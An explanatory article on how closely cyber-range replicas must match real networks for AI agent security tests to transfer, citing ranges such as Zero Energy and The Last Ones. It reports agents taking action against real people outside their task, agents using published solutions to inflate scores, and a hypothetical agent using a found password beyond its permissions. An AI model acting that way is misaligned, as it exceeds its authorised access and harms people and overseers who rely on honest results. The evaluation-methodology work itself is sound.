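# How closely a test replica must match the real system: fidelity and transfer in AI security testing

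## What a test replica is and what it means for a result to transfer

A test replica is a copy of a computer system on which engineers can run tests without touching the original. The target system is the real system, or class of systems, that they want to learn about. In security work the replica is usually a cyber range, a network of servers and workstations on which one side attacks and the other defends. Either side may now be an AI agent, a program in which a trained model picks and carries out one action after another without a person directing each step. Governments, AI developers and companies use tests on these replicas to judge how dangerous an attacking agent would be on a real network, or how far they could trust a defending agent there.

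Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate installations of Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions), signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The agent started on an attacker's machine that was connected to the network, but it had no account there. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator in the research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, although the builders had planted no route for them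 to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

A real company with a research division has to decide what the score of twelve out of twelve means for its own security. The range was small and had no security team or real users. It ran entirely on the premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage their accounts. A router configuration mistake let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The builders had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login secrets, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside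 other virtual machines. These differences suggest that a real company would be harder to break into. But Zorz also lists the absence of "legacy clutter", the old and half-forgotten systems that real companies accumulate, and these tend to help intruders. So the company cannot simply reduce the score by a fixed amount.

### Why the tests rarely run on live systems

The obvious reason to use a replica is to avoid damaging the real system. A defending agent that isolates a machine cuts off whoever is using it, and one that reboots a server ends everybody's session. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) starts from the premise that training on production systems (the ones a company works with) is unsafe.

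The other reason to use a replica is that training takes many attempts. Many agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Most of the early attempts are mistakes. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that this usually takes millions of interactions. The paper's own test network allows one action every five seconds, so a million would take about 58 days. A live network also can't simply be reset, so a second run would not start from the same state as the first. Robotics and self-driving cars met these problems earlier. *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques* (Nack and Bastian, 2024) traces "sim-to-real", the practice of training in a simulator and then moving the result to the real world, to those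 fields.

### Four kinds of replica

A simulation computes the effects of each action from a model, without running the real software. It costs the least to run and is by far the fastest kind of replica. It can also be very simple. In Yawning Titan, one of the simulators compared in *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (Drašar, Ruman and colleagues), a machine is little more than a record of whether an attacker has taken it over. The typical weakness of a simulation is that its model leaves things out. Du and Kiekintveld list login delays, actions that partly fail, services that depend on one another, and the traffic of ordinary users. Researchers accept these omissions for the sake of speed. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained its agent in a simulator because training on virtual machines would have taken too long,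 and then tested it on the target network. It notes that most work with such simulators never includes a test on the target network.

An emulation runs real operating systems and applications, usually on virtual machines. Zero Energy is an emulation, although news reports call it a simulated network. Commands take as long as they would on real equipment, and someone has to pay for the machines and set them up. The software behaves realistically because it is the same software that real networks run. But an emulation lacks whatever virtual machines do not support, as with the Windows protections in Zero Energy, and everything about a company that is not software. Du and Kiekintveld, for example, had to add a separate program to imitate people browsing, copying files and logging in.

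Hybrids combine the two. In FARLAND, a research framework that Drašar and colleagues describe, the agent goes through many simulated training runs and then one round of evaluation in emulation. CybORG, probably the best-known environment in the field, works in a similar way. Most of the training is then as cheap as simulation, but the builder has two environments to maintain and must keep them in agreement. That is harder than it sounds. Du and Kiekintveld cite CybORG's original report, in which agents trained in the simulation succeeded only 66% of the time in the emulator that its developers had built to match. (Some ranges instead lay virtual elements over real hardware; Finio and Downie, in *What is a cyber range?*, call these overlay ranges.)

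In a model-simulated environment, a language model writes the response to each of the agent's commands. There is no network to install, a new fictional company needs only a new description, and the only cost of each step is generating the text. The drawback is that the responses can be inconsistent. A file that the model invented at the third command may no longer exist at the fortieth, and a command that would fail on a real server may succeed because a successful response is plausible. Du and Kiekintveld's system is similar. A neural network learns from recordings of an eight-machine emulation to predict what will happen next, and the defending agent practises mostly against these predictions. Du and Kiekintveld retrain the network on fresh recordings throughout to keep its predictions accurate, and they score the agent in the emulation.

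### Fidelity, transfer and artefacts

Fidelity is how closely a replica matches the target system in the respects that matter for a stated claim, so it varies from claim to claim. Zero Energy, for example, is a fair match for the claim that an agent can find its own way through well-configured Windows services, but a poor one for any claim about whether a security team would notice the agent. Saika and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed way to quantify fidelity.

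Transfer is the extent to which a result found in the replica also holds in the target system. A high score in the replica is weak evidence of transfer. Saika and colleagues trained attacking agents in one simulator, CyberWheel, and ran them without further training in another, NetSecGame, using a hand-built translation between the two. One agent won 99.1% of its attempts in CyberWheel and 47.4% in NetSecGame. Another, trained with an extra component that blurs the differences between the simulators, won 60.5% and 45.2%. The first agent's large lead in CyberWheel nearly disappeared in NetSecGame. Neither simulator is a real network, so these figures don't indicate what success rates to expect in practice.

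An artefact is a feature that exists only because of how the replica was made and that can change the result. The router mistake in Zero Energy and the missing Windows protections are both artefacts. The absence of a security team is different, because the builders left the team out knowingly and could declare this in advance. People may notice an artefact only when they read through how the agent succeeded.

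### A twin of one system, or a range that stands for many

What it takes for a result to transfer depends on whether the replica copies one particular system. AISI has used replicas that do and replicas that don't. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* tested a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, a separate installation where engineers try out changes before release. The copy held no real data, and its defences exactly mirrored those of the production platform. For under £150 in model use, one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The findings applied equally to production. With this kind of replica, an engineer can check whether each finding transfers by looking at the real system's configuration.

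Even so, a twin may be faithful for one purpose and less so for another. AISI also recorded which monitoring tools detected the agent. A basic commercial tool raised no alert, and a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour. An intruder probably stands out more on a platform with no ordinary users at work than on a busy one, so the more advanced tool's result is less certain to transfer to the real system than the five-step chain.

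A range that stands for a class of systems has no single original to inspect, so conclusions drawn from it have to name the class. Zero Energy is one such range, as are the enterprise-like networks of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a public set of ranges for testing attacking agents. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it has access to the network. AISI did not commit to a conclusion about well-defended systems. Ranges of this sort are common because a faithful replica of every network would cost too much, whereas AISI did not have to build its staging copy,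 which already existed.

### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides the mismatches between a replica and the real system into two kinds. This framework came out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, all experienced in reinforcement learning for network defence.

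The virtualisation gap is the difference between the replica's network and the real one, including the people on it. If an agent could train on a production network, among real users and attackers, this gap would be zero. The modelling gap comes from the interface between the agent and the network. It would remain even if the agent trained there, because a reinforcement-learning agent cannot take a whole network as input. One workstation's disk may hold a terabyte, so somebody has to choose the few numbers the agent receives.

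| Gap | Part | An ordinary example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation | Network | A forgotten printer links two parts of the real office network. The replica has no printer. |
| Virtualisation | Hosts (individual machines) | Some staff have put off an update for months. Every laptop in the replica runs the latest version. |
| Virtualisation | Users | On the first morning after a holiday, dozens of people mistype their passwords. In the replica nobody ever does. |
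| Virtualisation | Attackers | A real intruder who meets a locked door tries another, or comes back in a month. The scripted one follows the same route every time. |
| Modelling | Observation | The defending agent receives a flag that reads "infected". A real helpdesk gets a complaint that a laptop is slow. |
| Modelling | Actions | A single "restore" command cures a laptop. A real technician has to find it, save the owner's files and reinstall Windows. |
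| Modelling | Time | Attacker and defender take turns, as in chess. In the office the intruder carries on while the technician works. |
| Modelling | Scoring | Losing the payroll server costs as many points as losing a spare laptop. |

The workshop participants called the "infected" flag a "magic" observation, meaning information that is easy to read out of a simulator but that no real monitoring tool could reliably supply. An agent that learns to depend on it can't count on having it after deployment. The parts also affect one another. A defending agent that trains without simulated users may learn to stop attacks by blocking everybody's work, because doing so doesn't lower its score. In Hicks and colleagues' view, the virtualisation gap also limits what a better interface can achieve, because no interface can teach an agent about something the replica does not contain. These claims come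 from practitioners' considered experience rather than from experiments that vary one part at a time, so the framework is better as a checklist than as a guide to which part matters most.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Hicks and colleagues wrote about agents that learn their task entirely from the replica. A language-model agent is already trained before it enters the replica, and it reads text and types commands much as a human operator would. The virtualisation gap still applies in full to language-model agents. It covers most of the caveats about Zero Energy, including the missing security team and the missing cloud services.

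The modelling gap carries over in part. Observation matters less, provided that the agent reads the output of real tools, because nobody has to reduce the network to a list of numbers. The problem returns if the builder substitutes imitation tools or tidy summaries. Actions matter as much as before, but they now depend on which tools the agent has. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, ranked 18 models by how far each could get through an intrusion unaided, then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, software that supplies a model with tools and steers its work. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model then matched the leader. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testers should assess the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together. The firm sells services in this area, but AISI also expects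 better supporting software to improve the results on Zero Energy.

An emulation runs in real time rather than in turns, but a slow agent is at no disadvantage if no defender is at work. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, and a company with security staff on duty around the clock would have had that long to catch it. Scoring can also make an emulation less realistic, even though the agent isn't learning from the score. On The Last Ones, AISI took no points off for actions that would have set off alerts, so a noisy success scored the same as a quiet one.

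The framework leaves out one mismatch because it is in the agent rather than the replica. AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards against cyber misuse disabled. Saika and colleagues note that language-model agents sometimes carry out several steps of an attack and then refuse to continue. If a company is worried about an attacker with an ordinary subscription, that attacker would therefore be using a different agent from the one that solved Zero Energy.

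## Stating the claim before building the replica

A replica can be faithful enough to test one claim but not another, so its builder has to decide what the test should show before choosing what to copy. A crash-test dummy has the weight and joints of a person but no lungs, so testers can use it to study neck injuries but not smoke inhalation.

Engineers who work with digital twins, computer models kept up to date with data from a physical system, hold much the same view. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) states that validation covers one intended purpose and that a new purpose calls for a new validation. By its standard, a model is valid if people would make the same decisions with it as with the real system. *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation* (2023) reports interviews with 19 practitioners and researchers,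 of whom 15 said or implied that the properties worth checking depend on what the twin is for. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the user picks the measurements that matter for the intended use, and an acceptable error for each, before collecting any data.

A replica can test a claim only if the claim specifies the agent and its tools, the access it starts with, the kind of network, and what counts as success. "This model is a cyber threat" specifies none of these. Hicks and colleagues recommend that the builder write down more, including which services the business must keep running, what the attacker wants, what the defenders may do, and which of these points the builder is unsure about. Most claims about agents in networks fall into five kinds, each of which needs a different replica.

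### The agent can do this at all

This claim is the easiest to support, because one genuine success is enough. The replica has to match the obstacles on the route, which are the software, its settings and the permissions. The agent needs the tools and time a real attacker would have. The replica can leave out security staff, ordinary users and most of the other machines, because being watched is not part of the claim.

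According to Thesis9, one criterion for "Critical", OpenAI's top danger rating for cybersecurity, is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI judged that the Zero Energy results support the rating. To test that claim, the builders had to get the hardening right and avoid planting a route, because a planted route would have made the attack partly their own work. The missing cloud services matter much less for this test.

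An attack's success must not depend on something that only the replica offers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent attacking agents into a commercial training network with 27 flags, short texts hidden on machines so that an attacker can prove having reached them. One team of agents collected 19. The researchers discarded the run because the agents had looked up published solutions, which don't exist for a real company's network, and they accepted only 14 of the flags as legitimate.

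A model's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might have solved it with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

### The agent can do this against a defended network

The replica must now include defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the defenders' effect by running the same attacking agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without defending agents, in one-hour sessions. On a network of 6 machines, the attacker captured all 6 flags when unopposed and none when defending agents covered every machine. On a network of 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30 flags when unopposed and none when every machine was defended. Defending only one machine achieved little, as the attacker still captured 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 of the 30 on the large one.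 On a separate range of about 20 machines that imitates a technology company, a defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

Leaving the defenders out of a replica may inflate an attacker's success enormously or hardly at all, depending on where the defenders are, what they are allowed to do and how quickly they act. The replica has to match all three. It also needs enough ordinary activity for an intruder to hide in, but it can leave out the contents of most files.

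The defending agents in these experiments had advantages that a company may lack. They held administrator passwords, and on the technology company's network they started half an hour before the attacker. A company that discovers an intruder days after the break-in has no head start. An hour is also far less time than either Astra model needed for Zero Energy, so an attacker that captures no flags in an hour might still capture some overnight.

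### The agent would do this unprompted

A propensity test can reproduce much less of the network but must reproduce much more of the agent's situation. An agent's choices depend on what it reads, so the replica has to match its instructions and permissions, the obstacle in its way, and any acceptable alternative. It hardly matters whether a Windows protection works exactly as it should unless the agent would run into it. The agent must also not recognize the replica as a test. Above all, nobody may tell the agent to do what the test is meant to see if it will choose to do. If its instructions order it to steal a password, the test can only show whether it is able to steal one.

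Capability tests sometimes reveal unprompted behaviour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people, which was not part of their task. The incident shows that such behaviour occurs, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary office work, because the agents were already attacking something on instruction.

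### This defence stops it

A replica for this claim needs users, or programs that imitate them, and a score that drops when they cannot work. On the 30-machine network, the defending agents beat the attacker by setting every machine to refuse incoming connections, which made every server unreachable. In a real company, that would have stopped the payroll run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags, so the outage did not lower the defenders' score.

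It also needs an attacker who tries more than one way in. On the 6-machine network, a single defender secured one of the two web servers within five minutes, but the attacker entered through the other, which had the same weakness. A scripted attacker that knew only the first server would have made the defence look perfect. A claim that a defence "stops" attackers covers every attacker of a given kind, so one failed attack supports it only weakly, and a failed attack by an agent without proper tools supports it even less. The builder may leave out whatever neither the attacker nor the defender could reach, such as a factory network with no connection to the office.

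### Agent A is better than agent B

Comparing two agents requires the least fidelity from a replica, because an error that affects both agents equally cancels out. If the lack of defenders adds ten points to each score, the difference between the scores stays the same. The replica must accurately reproduce anything that affects the two agents differently, and it must not be so easy or so hard that both get the same score.

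AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. On a set of shorter tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. If the lack of defenders and alert penalties raised both models' results equally, the seven-month estimate still holds. But a clumsy agent benefits more than a careful one when there are no alarms, so the results may be inflated by different amounts. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and it thinks its tests slightly underestimated them as a result. This error affects only the open models and makes the gap look wider than it is.

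Two models can also tie on simple networks but perform differently on a more complex one. Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the 6-machine and 30-machine networks equally well. On the technology company's network, Opus 4.6 achieved the 45% reduction, while alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The models tied on the simpler networks because locking every machine was enough there.

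### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A test without defenders overstates an attacking agent's success, while one that leaves the agent without the tools it needs understates it. The second error can be large, as when Booz Allen's 15th-ranked model matched the leader once it had a better harness. Some differences can shift the result in either direction. Thesis9 notes that a small range such as Zero Energy gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. For a claim about a defence, these effects are reversed, because anything that weakens the attacker makes the defence look better.

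A biased replica can still be useful if the builder knows the direction of the bias. Let q be the agent's success rate in the replica and p its success rate on the target system. If every difference makes the attack easier in the replica, then p ≤ q, and a low score is informative. For example, if the agent fails in all of 20 independent attempts, q is below about 14% with 95% confidence, so p is too. A high score would be much less informative, because p could be anywhere from zero to q. If every difference instead makes the attack harder in the replica, then q ≤ p, and a high score is informative.

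Zero Energy gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often an agent would succeed at a real company, because some of its differences from a real company made the attack easier and others made it harder. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", but it means a lower bound on what the models are capable of. That claim is about whether the models can carry out the attack at all, and twelve successes in twelve attempts are ample evidence for it.

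The direction of a replica's bias can also be hard to predict. Defenders normally make an attack harder, but a defending agent that holds the administrator passwords for every machine is also a target. A replica without that agent would lack one of the network's weak points, so its attack success rate would no longer be a safe upper bound on the real system's.

### The most realistic copy, or the smallest problem that will do

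Once the claim is stated, the builder must still decide how much of the real system to copy, and practitioners disagree about where to start. One view is that builders should make the copy as realistic as they can. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, argues for this from AISI's experience with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a server to find a hidden text. These challenges usually run on Linux alone, with every machine visible to every other, few false leads and hardly any monitoring. Ghanem calls much of the work they leave out "incredibly boring" for human players, but suspects that agents get stuck on it. Software that generates ranges automatically tends to omit the connections found in a real network, such as a PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of another part. A realistic copy is attractive because the builder need not guess in advance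 which of these details will matter.

Realistic replicas take a lot of time and skill to build, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that the models solved it on first use. Ghanem adds that the people with the skills to build such ranges are mostly busy defending real networks.

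Hicks and colleagues recommend starting from what they call a minimum viable problem. The builder keeps the decisions that the agent has to make and the causes that determine their outcomes, and simplifies the rest, such as the number of machines, the range of possible actions, and the changing habits of users and attackers. Once the small version works as expected, the builder adds realism back in steps. One reason to start small is that when an agent fails in a full copy of a company, it is hard to tell which detail was responsible. Hicks and colleagues also warn against custom-built simulations of middling realism, which may be complicated and still get the real network's behaviour wrong. Because the builder may pick the wrong causes to keep, they insist on checking even a simple replica against real software.

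Research on wireless networks offers some evidence that fitting a replica to the task works better than making each part accurate. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, define task-centric fidelity as how similarly the twin and the real network behave from the agent's point of view. That view consists of the states it observes, the actions open to it, the probability of each next state after an action, and the reward. The researchers sample these from both networks and calculate a single mismatch value, which measures how far the long-term rewards could drift apart if an agent took the same actions in both. They also give an upper bound on how much performance an agent can lose when it moves to the real network. The bound is a linear sum of the agent's shortfall in training and the mismatch value.

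To test this, they recorded 36 hours of traffic on a base station that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a streaming phone. They built 100 twins of varying quality, trained an agent in each, and ran all 100 agents on the real equipment. Twins with lower mismatch produced agents with better worst-case results. A twin's accuracy at predicting traffic was a much poorer guide to agent quality, and several twins that predicted well produced bad agents. Training only in the 5% of twins with the lowest mismatch gave an agent about as good as the best of the hundred. The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, since a poor twin may still produce a good agent by luck.

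A builder can use the same calculation to decide when to stop adding detail. If a radio map with one-metre squares gives nearly the same mismatch as one with ten-centimetre squares, the coarser map is good enough. The calculation is harder in security because it requires records of the real network under the behaviour in question, and few companies have records of many intrusions. The experiment also concerned agents that learn inside the twin, not language-model agents. It is still useful to ask whether changing each feature of a replica would alter what the agent sees, what it can do, or how the test scores it.

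The two views are closer than they sound, because Ghanem also starts from the risk in question and builds the range to suit it. They differ over what to do when nobody knows which causes matter, which is usually the case when the claim is that a strong agent can break into something. Even the builders of Zero Energy did not foresee the part their router mistake would play. A realistic copy is better for testing that kind of claim. A small problem is a better start for training a defender or comparing two agents, because the builder needs many runs and has to understand why they differ.

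Whichever approach the builder takes, a validity frame is a good way to record the outcome. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) describes it as a statement of the contexts in which a model gives valid results for a specific set of properties, and of the outside factors that could affect that validity. The idea goes back to the "experimental frames" that Zeigler introduced in the early 1980s. In *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, Liu and David (2025) reviewed 22 studies that used digital twins to develop AI. They found little attention to whether results carry over to reality, and they recommend such frames as a remedy.

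### An invented example: Calder Freight

Calder Freight is a hypothetical haulage firm with 400 hosts. Its IT manager wants an AI agent to handle routine maintenance, such as installing updates and closing old accounts, and has the budget for a 40-host replica to test it in first. Nobody at the firm watches the security alerts between 6 pm and 8 am.

The manager worries that somebody might hijack the agent, so the capability claim is that the agent, if told at 6 pm to copy the payroll database, can do so before the staff return at 8 am, starting from its own maintenance account. The manager also worries that the agent might overstep without being hijacked, so the propensity claim is that when a job needs a permission the agent lacks, the agent will use an employee's password it has come across instead of asking for access.

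| Feature | Needed for the capability claim | Needed for the propensity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A direct order to copy the database | An ordinary maintenance request that does not mention passwords |
| Accounts and permissions | The same as in the firm on every route to payroll, including administrator rights that everyone has forgotten | The agent's own permissions, and one job that they do not cover |
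| Software and settings | The same versions and settings as on the real machines | Good enough for the job to run normally |
| Security products | The same products, because they block actions as well as reporting them | Only those that the agent would notice during the job |
| People | Nobody, as on a real night | Somebody who answers requests for access, about as slowly as in the firm |
| Files and messages | Any that contain passwords or describe the network | A believable working day, with the password where staff really leave such things |
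| Tools | Whatever a hijacker could add | Exactly what the IT department would provide |
| Time | The full 14 hours | Long enough to wait for a reply |

The two columns conflict in several places, so the firm needs two set-ups of the twin, one for each question. Leaving security staff out of the capability test introduces no error, because the real firm has none on duty at night, but the same omission would invalidate a claim about an attack at noon.

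The 360 missing hosts are a bigger problem. If the agent reaches payroll in the twin, an engineer can check whether the same route exists on the real network. If the agent doesn't reach it, the firm has learned less, because the real route may pass through a host that the twin doesn't contain. The propensity test could overstate or understate the agent's tendency to misbehave. A password on an otherwise empty desktop would tempt the agent more than anything in the real office does, while an agent that suspected a trap would probably behave better than usual.

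## Copying the network, its weaknesses and its defences

Calder Freight's twin will contain one host in ten, and its builders will have to simplify much of what they do include. Each simplification changes what an agent encounters as it moves through the network. Most also leave traces in the transcript (the record of the agent's commands and their output), so a builder who knows what to look for can often spot a poor copy after one trial run.

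### Hosts and software versions

A program's version determines which published flaws it has. If the twin's file server runs an older version than the real one, an agent may get in through a known flaw that the firm fixed last year. An engineer can easily catch this error because the transcript shows which flaw the agent used. If the twin runs a newer version, the agent fails, and the firm does not learn that its real server is vulnerable. This error is harder to catch because the failed attempt looks the same as one against a well-maintained server.

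Matching versions matters less when an agent finds unpublished flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on current, off-the-shelf software and devices. The model found a previously unknown flaw in several release lines of a widely used open-source database, including the latest. A twin running any of those releases would have had the same flaw.

Most emulations also replace physical machines with virtual ones. Crussell and colleagues at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories tested the effect of this in *Virtually the Same* (2019). They sent requests from one machine to a web server on another, using both physical and virtual equipment. The web server behaved similarly on both, and so did the operating system, judging by the order in which programs made requests to it. The network traffic differed most. The way the machines divided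 data into packets varied widely, depending on the software driver for the virtual network card.

Such a difference would hardly affect an agent that types commands and reads the replies. But a defending program that learns to recognise attacks from the size and timing of packets could learn the quirks of a virtual network card instead, and then do badly on physical equipment. The experiment covered one simple web service, so it is weak evidence about a whole company network.

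It also compared only software that ran on both kinds of equipment, which excludes some software. Ghanem explained in 2025 that AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on powerful physical servers. AISI had considered containers, which are lighter, but they would have made it hard to include Windows machines or realistic monitoring. Virtual machines solved that problem, but in Zero Energy they were also why the builders switched off several Windows protections.

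### Which machine can reach which

In most companies, firewalls divide the network into segments, and a machine in one segment can open only certain connections to machines in another. If a builder leaves the firewalls out, the agent can scan the network once, see everything, and go straight to the most promising machine. It never has to take over one machine to reach another, or back out of a dead end. A transcript with a single scan at the start and no later exploration suggests that the copy has too little segmentation.

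The technology-company range that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used has seven segments. With no defender present, the better of two attacking sessions took 4 hours 11 minutes, and the agent discovered 13 of the roughly 20 machines and took control of 11. In a copy with all the machines on one segment, it would probably have found the rest within minutes.

A copy can also be too strict. Real firewall rules contain exceptions left over from old projects, and a builder who works from the official network diagram will miss them. The agent then fails to cross a boundary that it could cross at the real firm. Calder Freight's engineers can avoid this by exporting the rules from the real firewalls.

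### Accounts and privileges

Attackers often get further with a stolen password than with a software flaw. A 2024 advisory from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, describes a test on a real organisation. CISA's red team, specialists who play the attacker, took over one part of the network completely but could not move into the Windows part because it had no working credentials for it. The team got into the Windows part separately by phishing (tricking staff with false messages), found unprotected administrator credentials there, and could then move freely. It also reached a partner organisation whose network had a trust relationship with the first organisation's.

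A careless copy could remove the barrier that stopped the team. Builders usually create accounts with a script, and the simplest script gives every machine the same administrator password. In the transcript, the agent then tries the first password it finds on one machine after another and succeeds each time. Real companies do reuse passwords, but the copy should reuse them only as much as the real network does.

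Accounts in a replica can also be too tidy. If the builder assigns permissions from a list of job titles, nobody has administrator rights left over from an old job, and an agent that collects several working passwords still gains very little access.

Calder Freight's accounts and permissions fit in one directory, so the firm can copy all of them even though it can't copy all its machines. But if an administrator's password is in a file on one of the 360 hosts left out of the twin, the twin will contain the account but no way for the agent to get into it. The twin also leaves out customers' networks, so it can't show whether an intruder could continue into one.

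### Why a smaller network is easier to search

Suppose ten of Calder Freight's 400 hosts (2.5%) have a weakness, meaning any flaw or setting an attacker can use. The builder of a 40-host twin keeps all ten, because the test is about them, and fills the other 30 places with hosts that have no weakness. As a result, 25% of the twin's hosts are weak.

If the agent checks hosts one at a time in random order, and K of the N hosts are weak, it will check (N + 1)/(K + 1) hosts on average to find the first weak one. At ten minutes per host, the search takes the following times:

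| Network | Hosts | Weak hosts | Share that is weak | Average checks to find the first | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real firm | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 36.5 | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| Twin that keeps every weakness | 40 | 10 | 25% | 3.7 | 37 minutes |
| Twin that keeps the proportion | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 20.5 | 3 hours 25 minutes |

Keeping every weakness makes the search almost ten times shorter. Under a time limit, a search that would probably fail on the real network can be certain to succeed in the twin. Suppose that only one host offers a route to the payroll database, and that the twin includes it. The agent can check 84 hosts in the 14 hours of the test, so on the real network it has a 21% chance (84 in 400) of finding the right one. In the twin, it is certain to find that host because it can check all of them in 6 hours 40 minutes.

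A small replica can preserve the number of weak hosts or their proportion, but not both. If the firm keeps the proportion, the search is still little more than half as long as on the real network, and the twin has only one of the firm's ten weaknesses. Many attacks combine two or more weaknesses. Ten weak hosts make 45 possible pairs, any of which might open a route that neither host opens alone, while a single weak host makes none. The firm couldn't use this twin to test a repair either, because fixing its only weakness would make the twin look secure although nine others remained in the real network.

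The calculation exaggerates the effect for some networks. Agents don't search at random, and a scan can examine hundreds of machines at once. If 300 of the firm's hosts are laptops with the same set-up, an agent that checks one learns most of what it needs to know about the rest. So the N in the formula is the number of hosts worth checking separately. If the agent is looking for passwords in people's files, though, every laptop counts towards N, because each one holds different files.

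A large share of the machines in a test range can be vulnerable. In the network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, ten of the 30 machines were web servers with the same weakness, and the attacker could get in through any of them.

One remedy is to add lightweight hosts that answer like real ones but do little else. Another is to adjust the agent's time after the test. If the agent spent three hours searching the twin and two hours using what it found, the engineer should multiply only the search time by ten. That gives 32 hours on the real network, more than the 14 available. Cutting the whole time limit to a tenth would be wrong, because cracking a password takes as long in a small network as in a large one.

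Weaknesses can also appear during testing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. If nobody resets a replica between runs, later agents may use access that earlier ones gained, which would inflate the success rate.

### The Last Ones: a planted route

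Many ranges contain a planted route, a series of weaknesses that the builder has arranged so that an attacker can reach the goal. All of AISI's earlier ranges had one. In The Last Ones, the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the range's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and that testers score a run by how many it reaches.

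A planted route guarantees that a solution exists and makes unfinished attempts comparable. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power that a model used during the attack added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a limit.

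In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

The later version also completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In any replica, a failure is evidence only about the part where the agent got stuck.

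The Last Ones had no defenders and lacked the defensive software that companies often have. AISI concluded in April that such ranges would soon be so easy that results on them would no longer distinguish the strongest models. It planned harder ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

### Zero Energy: no planted route

Zero Energy has the stronger controls but lacks the response. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a "threat-modelled, security design reviewed enterprise network", meaning that the builders worked out how attackers might approach the network and experts then examined the design. The reviewers included the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

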